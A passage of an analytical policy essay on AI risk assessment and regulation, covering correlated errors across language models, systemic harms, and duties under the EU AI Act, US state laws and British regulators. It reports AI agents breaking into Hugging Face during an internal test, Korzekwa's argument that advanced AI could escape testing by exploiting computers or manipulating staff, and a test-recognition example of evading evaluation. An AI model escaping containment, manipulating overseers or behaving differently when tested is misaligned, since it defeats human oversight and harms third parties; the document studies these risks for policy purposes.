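Much of the later research is about hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that used language models to rank real CVs for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none.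 Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of these rejections may not have been mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that getting a job matters, rather than getting an interview. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use, though a shared algorithm may change which ten. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when a single algorithm determines the result.

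This reply is persuasive for hiring, but it does not apply to the hospitals. When a firm fills its vacancy, the next candidate remains available to other firms, whereas one hospital's failure does not protect another. The total number of failures is not fixed, and all 100 hospitals can fail on the same day.

### Whether different models fail separately

The hospitals could try to reduce the danger by buying different models. A fault peculiar to one supplier would then not affect them all, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary software in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on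 the same hard parts of a problem.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would pick the same one a third of the time, but these models did so about 60% of the time. In a set of 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with an expected 13%.

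Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a hospital that wants two excellent models to check each other, since the best models may also have the most similar errors.

Part of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard enough that most models get them wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that accounted for question difficulty. The excess agreement became much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs of models.

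However, an analyst has to infer which questions are hard from how often the models get them wrong. If all the models are alike, a question they all get wrong for some other reason will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They cannot yet say whether the models are independent or the whole set is too similar for the method to work.

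If a hospital uses two models that each misjudge 10% of patients, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for 1% of patients. If they fail on the same patients, for whatever reason, both will be wrong for 10%, and the second model is useless as a check. The remedy depends on why they fail together. If the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, a model trained differently might catch it. If the cases are inherently difficult, the hospital may need another test or a specialist. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, so buyers may be able to find a useful second opinion without giving up accuracy.

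Errors that models share can also distort the evidence about safety. Developers often use one AI model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that a team of AI agents with the same underlying model can all fail on one unusual input, and that their consensus may make the wrong answer look reliable.

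### Harms that no single review can find

A shared failure at least shows up in each hospital once it happens. Some other harms may never appear in a review of one use, however long the reviewer waits. Bengio and colleagues use the term "systemic risks" for those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses it differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

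Employment is one example. An office that finds its letter-writing assistant accurate might decide not to replace a junior employee who leaves. That decision injures nobody, but if thousands of offices do the same, young people may struggle to find a first job. Lost wages fall outside ISO/IEC's definition of harm, so an analyst who wants to count them has to say so.

The evidence for such an effect is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other research found that since late 2022, employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but has held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT appeared. Most studies have to estimate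 which jobs AI could affect, because data on who actually uses it are scarce.

Loss of trust in information is even harder to measure. A single fake recording may deceive and harm no one, but if fakes become common, people may start to doubt genuine recordings too. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Yet only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. That count would miss undetected fakes, so it is weak evidence that the problem is small, though it does show how little direct evidence there is that the problem is large.

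Market concentration can also result from many reasonable decisions. If every hospital chooses the best model, they may all end up with the same supplier, which could then raise its prices or withdraw the product. New competitors would find it hard to enter the market because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on systemic risks covers employment and human autonomy but not market concentration.

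Demand does not always become concentrated when many buyers use the same model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studied a freight market in which language models make the choices. On the first day, the models' choices were extremely similar. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings changed in response to those choices. The paper also cites an experiment in which people learned to differ from one another when they were rewarded for it, but language models stayed about as similar as before. A market may therefore need rules or prices that spread demand, because the models may not spread it on their own.

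A shared model may also prevent people from discovering something better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In one of their simulations, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they may all abandon it. Splitting them into groups with separate records makes it more likely that at least one group will stick with the better option. Similarly, if a shared medical model stopped recommending a good treatment after a few bad results, no hospital would notice the mistake, because none would have patients taking it.

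Another solution is to have one system pool all the information that the separate algorithms started with. In a related simulation of hiring, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms did about as well or better this way. The researchers doubt whether anyone could do this in practice. Many online platforms already experiment with less promising options too, which reduces the danger.

Checking each part of a system more thoroughly, such as a car's brakes, is not enough to make the whole safe. After Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but run-down public services had also contributed to the harm, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on risk governance.

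The same essay recommends that organisations assess the risks of their own uses and not systemic ones. This is reasonable, since a clinic cannot study the national job market, but somebody else then has to assess the systemic risks. Tegmark and colleagues call assessing societal effects a central goal of risk assessment, and also very challenging. Some of the possible effects remain conjecture. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that many small losses of personal autonomy could add up to a wider breakdown in society.

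### Which statements about the whole are useful

In the power grid example, the statement "AI fails once in nine million uses" would be true but would badly mislead the grid's operator. A statement of total expected harm is more useful if it includes the weights and each use's share of the total. A government could use it to decide how much to spend on prevention, and where.

Condemning every use because of the grid would be the opposite mistake. A total ban on the model would prevent all 10,200 units of expected harm, but a ban on only the grid adjustments would prevent 10,000 of them and leave people with all but one in a million of the uses. One bad use is evidence about the others only if they share the cause of the harm. If the model caused a blackout because it misread negative numbers, someone should check how it handles numbers in letters and appointments. But if the blackout happened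 because an engineer gave the model the wrong permissions, the letters would be no less safe than before.

Trends in reported harm are informative when changes in use, harm per use, and reporting are separated. Bengio and colleagues show that monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. People may be making more such content, the content may be doing more harm, or journalists may be reporting more of it. Suppose use of a product doubles while its failure rate halves. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the product has become safer, even though the total harm to the country is unchanged.

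Statements about shared dependence, such as "70 of our 100 hospitals use the same model", are the easiest useful ones to verify because they require no estimate of failure rates or harm. A health ministry could use a questionnaire to find out which hospitals use the model, then ask those 70 how they would treat patients if it failed in all of them on the same day.

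## Placing legal duties on models, on uses or on both

If one model puts emergency patients in the wrong order at 70 hospitals, the developer that trained it, the software company that built it into a product for emergency departments, and the hospitals that chose to use the product could each have done something to prevent it. A lawmaker who wants to prevent the next failure has to decide which of them should have legal duties.

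Two kinds of harm are good tests of any proposal for placing legal duties. One occurs before a product has customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. The other occurs in a single workplace. In a hypothetical case, nurses at one hospital type "CP" for chest pain when entering symptoms. The triage software, which ranks patients for treatment, interprets "CP" as cerebral palsy, and a man who may be having a heart attack waits two hours. Nurses at the other 69 hospitals using the software type the words in full, so the error does not occur there.

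### Who knows, who can act and who is within reach

A legal duty works best when it falls on whoever has the information to carry it out. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, while a hospital using the model knows how its nurses write and how many of them work at night. A law can require each to tell the other what it knows, but nurses are unlikely to think of reporting details such as the abbreviations they use.

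Lawmakers can also ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in the model makes it underrate any patient whose speech is slurred. The developer could correct it once for £2 million. If 1,000 hospitals each spent £5,000 a year on extra checks instead, they would pay £5 million a year in total, and some would still miss cases. The hospital can prevent the "CP" error more cheaply, because it can tell its nurses to type the two words in full, while the developer would have to study the shorthand of every hospital that might use its model.

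A legal duty is of little use if no court can enforce it, and a model's developer, unlike a hospital that uses the model, may be based abroad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. However, a regulator has only a few large developers to watch, compared with thousands of hospitals and millions of offices.

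When the company best placed to act is outside a lawmaker's jurisdiction, the lawmaker can regulate its customers instead. A country could bar its hospitals from using a model unless the developer supplies the model's test results. The developer then has a commercial reason to supply them, at least if the country buys enough to matter to the developer.

### The European Union's rules for uses and for models

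The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on both models and uses. Because the statute sets out both, courts do not have to infer from a phrase whether to judge safety as a whole or use by use, as they did with American chemicals law.

Some of the rules for uses are outright bans, which have applied since February 2025 and hold however good the model is. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it to give people a social score that leads to unjustified treatment.

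The Act classes some other uses as high-risk and allows them on conditions. One group consists of listed uses, such as hiring and firing, marking exams, scoring people's credit and ranking emergency patients. The other covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and many medical devices. These conditions were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

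The rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which other companies can build into their products. Since August 2025, developers of new ones have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

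To decide which models fall into this stricter group, the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Engineers often estimate the amount with a rule of thumb:

> training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 and put it over the threshold, though a user might struggle to tell the two models apart.

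The threshold's advantage is that a developer can work out the figure before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do or who will buy it. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can put a model below the threshold into the stricter group.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It centred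 on duties for high-risk uses, which will not apply for more than another year.

Individual countries can add their own penalties. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, makes it a crime not to adopt the required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Since the European duties don't begin until December 2027, it is unclear how much prosecutors can use the decree before then.

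### One model on its way to a hospital

Suppose the triage software contains a model above the computing threshold. The Act divides the work roughly as follows.

| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which trains the model | Test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, inform companies that build on it | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
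| The software company, which sells the triage product | Manage the product's risks, check its data, write instructions, make human oversight possible, show before sale that the product meets the requirements | From 2 December 2027 |
| The hospital, which uses the product | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the product, keep its logs, report problems | From 2 December 2027 |

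Under these rules, the hospital has the best chance of finding the "CP" mistake, because its staff can compare the software's ranking with the actual patient. If they find that the product is dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and tell the software company and the authorities. The company could then change the product to query unclear abbreviations at all 70 hospitals, even if the developer never heard about the mistake.

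The slurred-speech flaw would be handled differently. A single hospital may see too few patients with slurred speech to notice a pattern, whereas the software company can compare reports from all its customers. But the company can't retrain the developer's model, so it depends on what the developer tells it and is willing to change.

The division of duties also changes if the hospital changes the purpose. Suppose it buys a general assistant for writing letters and then uses it for triage. The hospital has turned an ordinary product into a high-risk one, so the Act gives it the duties listed for the software company in the table. That makes sense, because only the hospital knows about the new use, but few hospitals have the staff to carry out a manufacturer's duties.

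Legal duties on uses are harder to apply if a nurse starts asking an AI assistant which patient to see first and tells nobody. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls the use of unapproved tools "shadow AI". According to Mondaq, the Centre advised organisations in September 2026 to find out what their employees need and offer them secure alternatives, and did not recommend a complete ban. A manager who follows this advice is more likely to learn what the nurse is doing than one who threatens punishment.

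The AI Act is only one of the laws that apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists five European laws that can impose duties on those who supply or use AI agents, including those on data protection and the security of digital products. Which laws apply depends on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. A hospital that gave an agent access to patients' records would therefore already have data protection duties, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

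The Act is less clear about harm before release. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an agent in a sealed test environment falls under the exclusion, while a regulator could reply that the test became a real-world one when the agent escaped. Even if the regulator's argument succeeded, the regulator could act only after the break-in.

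### Developer laws and employer laws in American states

California has gone further in addressing harm that models could cause before release. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using models internally.

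Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is injured. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fall outside both categories. The heart patient's two-hour wait would also fall outside them, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

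Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are also aimed at developers of large models. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Whether any of these measures applies depends on the size of the model or the company, not on what customers do with the product.

California's ban on AI-only firing decisions places the duty on a use instead of a model. It applies to employers whether they use the most advanced model or a simple scoring program, so they can't avoid it by switching to a smaller model. A court can find out who made a decision without knowing how the software was trained. The ban is weaker where a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, because a person has then formally made the decision.

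A state can have laws on both models and uses because the two are compatible. It can also impose duties without a new statute. TLT (2026), a British law firm, reports that Florida is seeking "unprecedented restrictions" on OpenAI's future model development in a lawsuit over child safety. If a court granted them, harm in one use would lead to limits on the model for everyone.

### Britain's sector regulators

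Britain has no law for the most advanced models and relies largely on each sector's regulators. According to TLT, policymakers there still prefer practical tools to prescriptive rules for AI. The government's latest tool is a guide that helps public bodies check a project against nine categories of risk.

Some evidence supports this approach. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, reviewed how these firms use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their software. It found that the value they got depended on their governance, controls and human oversight, not on which model they chose. A regulator can inspect a bank's governance, controls and oversight without knowing how the developer trained the model. But the review was about the value of AI in cyber defence, so it doesn't show that the choice of model makes little difference to harm.

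Sector regulators could deal with the "CP" mistake reasonably well because they already inspect hospitals. They could do much less about an agent that escapes during a test, because AI developers are outside their sectors. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including a lack of controls on training and internal use and the absence of any power to halt a release. AISI tests models, but it is not a regulator and developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

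In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as energy suppliers, and not to the AI companies.

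On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that detailed rules and a consultation will follow. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it is based.

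On that reading, Britain would regulate foreign developers through their customers. The problem is that a developer's duties would then depend on who buys its model. The rules that the bill would reform cover essential services, such as energy and transport, and some digital services. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says that they "do not cover the whole economy". A modest model used in a power station could fall under the bill, while a more dangerous one used only in small offices might not. In September, ministers were exploring a separate power that would suit dangerous models better. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, describes it as a power to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

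Elle Smith also worries that developers will keep their models away from Britain. She cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States, and she attributes the delays to regulation. However, Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act and still had more than half as many delays, so other laws or ordinary business reasons probably explain some of them.

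### Whether rules for uses are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for concentrating on uses. They say that AI moves slowly into work where mistakes have serious consequences, because existing regulation and ordinary caution hold it back. Most of the roughly 50 applications they had earlier listed for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, used statistical methods that were decades old. If that pattern continues, lawmakers have time to write rules for each important use as it appears.

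The response to the Flash Crash of 2010 is an example of regulating a use rather than a model. Share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works whatever program is doing the trading, so regulators don't have to revise it for every new model.

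For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty. They think drastic measures to stop a superintelligent AI from escaping control would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Their approach handles harm in a particular workplace well, and they give a real example. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. Hospitals could discover that the tool failed, but only Epic could rebuild it,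 so even this case calls for a duty on the maker as well as on the hospital.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". A few incidents during testing do not refute a claim about where most risk lies. But no customer had put the agents involved to use, so a rule on uses would have applied to nobody, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks did nothing to delay the harm. Resilience would have helped, because a well-defended company can resist an attack wherever it comes from. But if the law relies on resilience alone, potential victims must pay to protect themselves from other people's experiments.

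techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, wants rules to distinguish between services. techUK's *Children Online* (2026) deals only with children's safety, but its reasoning applies more widely. A companion chatbot that simulates intimacy and a tutoring tool in a school may look alike to a lawmaker who regulates "chatbots". techUK would instead ask whether a service encourages strong emotional attachment, whether it personalises its replies in ways that deepen dependence, and whether the children using it are already vulnerable.

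techUK also object to thresholds based on a service's size, because some of the most harmful places online are not the largest. One could say the same of thresholds for computation, since a small model can be harmful in a badly designed companion. techUK's members would bear the cost of broader rules, so the association has an interest in narrow ones, but it does accept stricter requirements for functions such as messages between children and strangers.

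A regulator who assessed the triage software as a service would probably ask how it handles unclear notes, but might still miss "CP", because all 70 hospitals use the same service and only one uses the abbreviation. A model in training is not yet a service, so this kind of assessment would also begin only after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether checks before sale come too late

Korzekwa objects to a common plan for regulating AI, in which a company builds a system, has it evaluated, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Product safety usually works this way, and the approach suits cars because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. But he argues that an advanced AI system may escape its test environment during development by exploiting a flaw in the computers or manipulating the people who work on it.

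He also doubts that evaluating the finished product would be reliable. In one of his examples, a researcher simulating evolving creatures wanted to remove any mutation that made them reproduce faster. The researcher tested each mutant in a separate environment, but reproduction rates later rose anyway because the creatures had evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

The incidents of 2026 support Korzekwa's point about timing, although they did far less damage than the catastrophes that concern him. He offers no alternative scheme and accepts that product-safety rules may be useful as part of a mix. The obvious additions would be duties to contain and monitor a model during training, and to report on its use inside the company, as California requires. These duties would not reveal what "CP" means at one hospital, so a country that regulated only development would still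 need someone to monitor the model's use in the emergency department.

In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a much more attractive case for product safety rules. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* quotes him as saying that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". His better argument, reported in The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*, is that people buy milk without worrying about whether it is safe because regulation provides a "safety floor". A hospital can't inspect a model for hidden flaws, just as a shopper can't test milk for bacteria, so both need someone else to check beforehand.

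Leong (2026), in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*, lists what Microsoft's president, Smith, wants governments to require: outside evaluation of models before release, controls that can stop an autonomous system, and notice to anyone whose computers a rogue agent has entered. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, adds incident reporting to the list. Smith praised the voluntary accord that several AI companies had signed at the White House but said it was no longer enough, because the less responsible companies were the main concern. Microsoft sells AI and could afford to comply with such duties more easily than a small competitor could, but his objection to relying on voluntary promises is still sound.

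The comparison between AI and milk regulation is too simple if taken literally. As Hindustan Times' *'AI is less regulated than milk'* notes, various countries already have laws that cover AI, and the European rules go far beyond what a washing machine needs. Milk also has few uses and well-known dangers, so an inspector can test for bacteria and learn most of what a customer needs to know. A minimum safety standard for models would not protect the patient with chest pain, just as dairy rules do not protect someone who leaves the carton in the sun.

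Milk is a better comparison for harm before sale, because inspectors visit the dairy as well as testing the milk. Smith's proposed evaluation before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, but the proposed brake and duty to notify victims could apply during testing if the law were written to cover it. European law already has a partial equivalent of the duty to notify. Since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq, manufacturers of digital products have had 24 hours to give an early warning after learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product. That rule covers attacks on the product, whereas Smith wants companies to report attacks carried out by it.

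Leong quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as proposing to surround unpredictable models with "strong, deterministic system design", human controls and reliable procedures. A lawmaker could require this of a developer during testing and of a software company before sale. The developer might have to test the model in an environment with no internet access, and the software company might have to include a fixed rule that the triage software must show a nurse any abbreviation it finds before it ranks the patient.

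## Wording a safety claim and withdrawing it

A company can test a product properly and still mislead people by labelling it "safe". Under American pesticide law, a pesticide is "misbranded", and so illegal to sell, if its labelling is false or misleading. A federal regulation, 40 CFR 156.10, gives examples. In the August 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, these include claims that a pesticide is "safe", "harmless" or "nontoxic to humans and pets", even if the label adds "when used as directed".

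### Why a condition does not rescue the word

EPA does not let pesticide sellers label a product "safe when used as directed", although that claim covers only a particular use and EPA makes a similar judgement itself. It registers a pesticide only if it expects no unreasonable harm from ordinary use.

The regulation gives no reason for this, but EPA's guidance shows that the agency is concerned about what buyers will infer. In 2021 EPA objected to labels that call a product "free of" some active ingredient, because readers might conclude that the product is safe, or safer than others. The rule covers even true statements if they give a false impression. Its list, as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, also includes vague or comparative statements about safety, such as "Contains all natural ingredients". In a 2008 reply about an advertisement that ended with the word "Safe", published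 in *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers*, EPA pointed out that the law forbids selling a pesticide with claims substantially different from those in its registration.

The phrase "when used as directed" is probably a problem because it mentions a condition without stating it. The directions for a lawn spray may be to wear gloves and keep children off the grass until it dries, but a buyer who has already read "safe" has less reason to look for them. The phrase also makes the seller's claim hard to disprove, because anyone who gets hurt has probably failed to follow some direction.

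A similar rule would partly suit advertisements for AI products, since a parent can't tell from "safe when used responsibly" what responsible use would be. But a pesticide seller who can't write "safe" still has to print warnings, directions and first-aid advice that EPA has reviewed. Most AI products have no such label, so their sellers might switch to "trusted" or "responsible", which are vaguer and even harder to refute.

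A ban on comparisons would also deprive buyers of useful information. A hospital choosing between two versions of an assistant, for example, wants to know which makes fewer serious errors. Engineers could hardly write a safety case without the word "safe". A better rule for AI would cover only labels and advertisements, and allow "safe" if the purpose, the conditions and the tolerable level of harm appeared beside it. However, the labels would be longer, so fewer people would read them to the end.

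### What companies and researchers mean by "safety"

Companies already use the word "safety" very broadly. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. They collected the documents by July 2025, searching each company's site for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust". They used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks at how a text establishes authority and whom it makes responsible.

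The companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society. They were much less clear about accountability, meaning who must explain and justify a harm after it happens. Google, for example, warned that users might trust an AI system's answers too much, and separately advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also presented safety as a continuous process of testing, monitoring and correction, which nobody can finish before release.

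OpenAI wrote that it was "committed to keeping powerful AI safe". That may be a fair description of its work, but it gives a buyer nothing to check, because a company can go on saying it after any accident. A claim such as "Fewer than three bad replies a month reach patients" can turn out to be false, so a buyer can check it.

De and colleagues interpreted selected texts and did not count how often companies say each thing. They also started from a broad view of safety that includes equitable access and transparency, and they searched for the word "responsibility", so they unsurprisingly found a lot about it. These choices don't explain the vagueness about accountability as easily, because they searched for "accountability" too.

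Researchers have also widened the term. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual broadening of the meanings of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It later came to include single incidents, adults at work and online messages.

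Fearnley and Habli start from a definition of safety close to ISO/IEC's. They argue that in AI the word has spread "horizontally" to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and "vertically" to milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. They attribute this partly to the technology, since a system that adapts its replies to millions of people can do harm that older machines could not.

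They argue that expanding a word for harm has both good and bad effects, and do not say which are greater. People may recognise suffering they used to overlook, but they may also take the worst cases less seriously. The expansion also creates a practical problem for contracts. A school may buy a "safe" chatbot believing that it will not make lonely pupils lonelier, while the supplier has only tested whether it gives out instructions for weapons. Neither is misusing the word, so the contract has to name the harms that "safe" covers.

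### A goal that reads like a result

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, published in October 2026, covers the company's progress as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with the public's. The report has five main parts, or "pillars", and the first has the heading "The technical problems of AI safety are solved".

The first heading in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states a goal. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that the report lays out how Anthropic defines success, and the five headings describe the world as it would be if the company succeeded. Another heading describes AI developers everywhere following safe practices backed by law, which is plainly not the case in 2026. The web page that introduces the report lists all five headings, so anyone who reads the whole list can work out that the first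 is a goal too.

A reader who sees the heading on its own could easily take it for a result. It is in the present tense, and the table of contents lists it under "Our assessment", in a report presented on its cover as taking stock of progress. The heading has also appeared without the rest of the list, as the title of Davis's column for the audiovisual trade, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Davis understood it as a "particularly bold objective", but someone who saw only her headline would not know that.

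In the text under the heading, Anthropic admits to unsolved problems. Davis quotes the ending, where the company says that its safeguards still block many legitimate researchers and that checking who should be exempt can take days or weeks. She also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, as saying the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

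Anthropic used very different language for investors before it sold shares to the public in November. Its prospectus devoted about 80 of 261 pages to risk factors, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a warning that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would be adequate. A prospectus isn't neutral either, because a company protects itself from lawsuits by warning of everything that might go wrong.

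Putting "Goal:" in front of the heading would have prevented the confusion, and Anthropic words some of its other goals much more carefully. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal concerning jailbreaks of its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The company wanted to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find at least as much as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It explained how it would measure success and said it had "moderate confidence" of achieving it. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing the method with reward programmes it had run from April to September. Readers can see what Anthropic promised and when it says it succeeded, although the company made the comparison itself.

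### A form for a claim that people can rely on

A claim that a product is safe needs more detail than a goal does, because people will act on it. The table gives a template for such a claim and fills it in for the invented clinic, where staff check an assistant's draft replies to patients. Suppose the clinic has now run a longer trial.

| Item | What to state | The clinic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, software and settings tested | Version 4.2 of the assistant, with the model the supplier used during the trial |
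| Purpose | The jobs it may do | Drafting replies about appointments, repeat prescriptions and test results that a doctor has reviewed |
| Users | Who operates it, and who is affected | Trained receptionists and nurses; the clinic's adult patients |
| Safeguards | What has to be working | A person approves every reply; any message that mentions a symptom goes to a nurse |
| Harm and limit | Which harms count, and how much is tolerable | Seriously wrong replies that reach patients; fewer than three a month on average |
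| Evidence | What the tests found | Over six months, 120 of 12,000 drafts had a serious error; staff caught 370 of 400 planted errors |
| Not covered | Uses, people and harms left out | New symptoms, children, distress caused by a reply's tone |
| Who judged it | The person or body that accepted the evidence | The clinic's safety officer, who has no tie to the supplier |
| Expiry | When the claim lapses | After 12 months, or earlier if something important changes |

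The evidence supports the limit. The assistant makes about 20 serious errors a month and staff miss 7.5% of them, so on average about 1.5 bad replies a month reach patients. Chance affected both counts, but even if the true error and miss rates were at the high end of the range consistent with the trial's results, an average of about 2.5 a month would reach patients.

When nobody can measure a rate, a safety claim should at least show how confident its author is. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims of different strengths. It calls one danger "very unlikely" and another only "somewhat unlikely", names the models the argument covers, and includes a section on limitations. These words are less exact than numbers, but they still let a critic identify the weakest claim and challenge it.

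The form includes who judged the evidence because testing a product is different from approving it. A supplier may advertise that a government institute tested its model, and buyers may assume that the institute was satisfied. The pesticide rule also forbids sellers to imply that a federal agency endorses their product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so and recommends that it do so next time.

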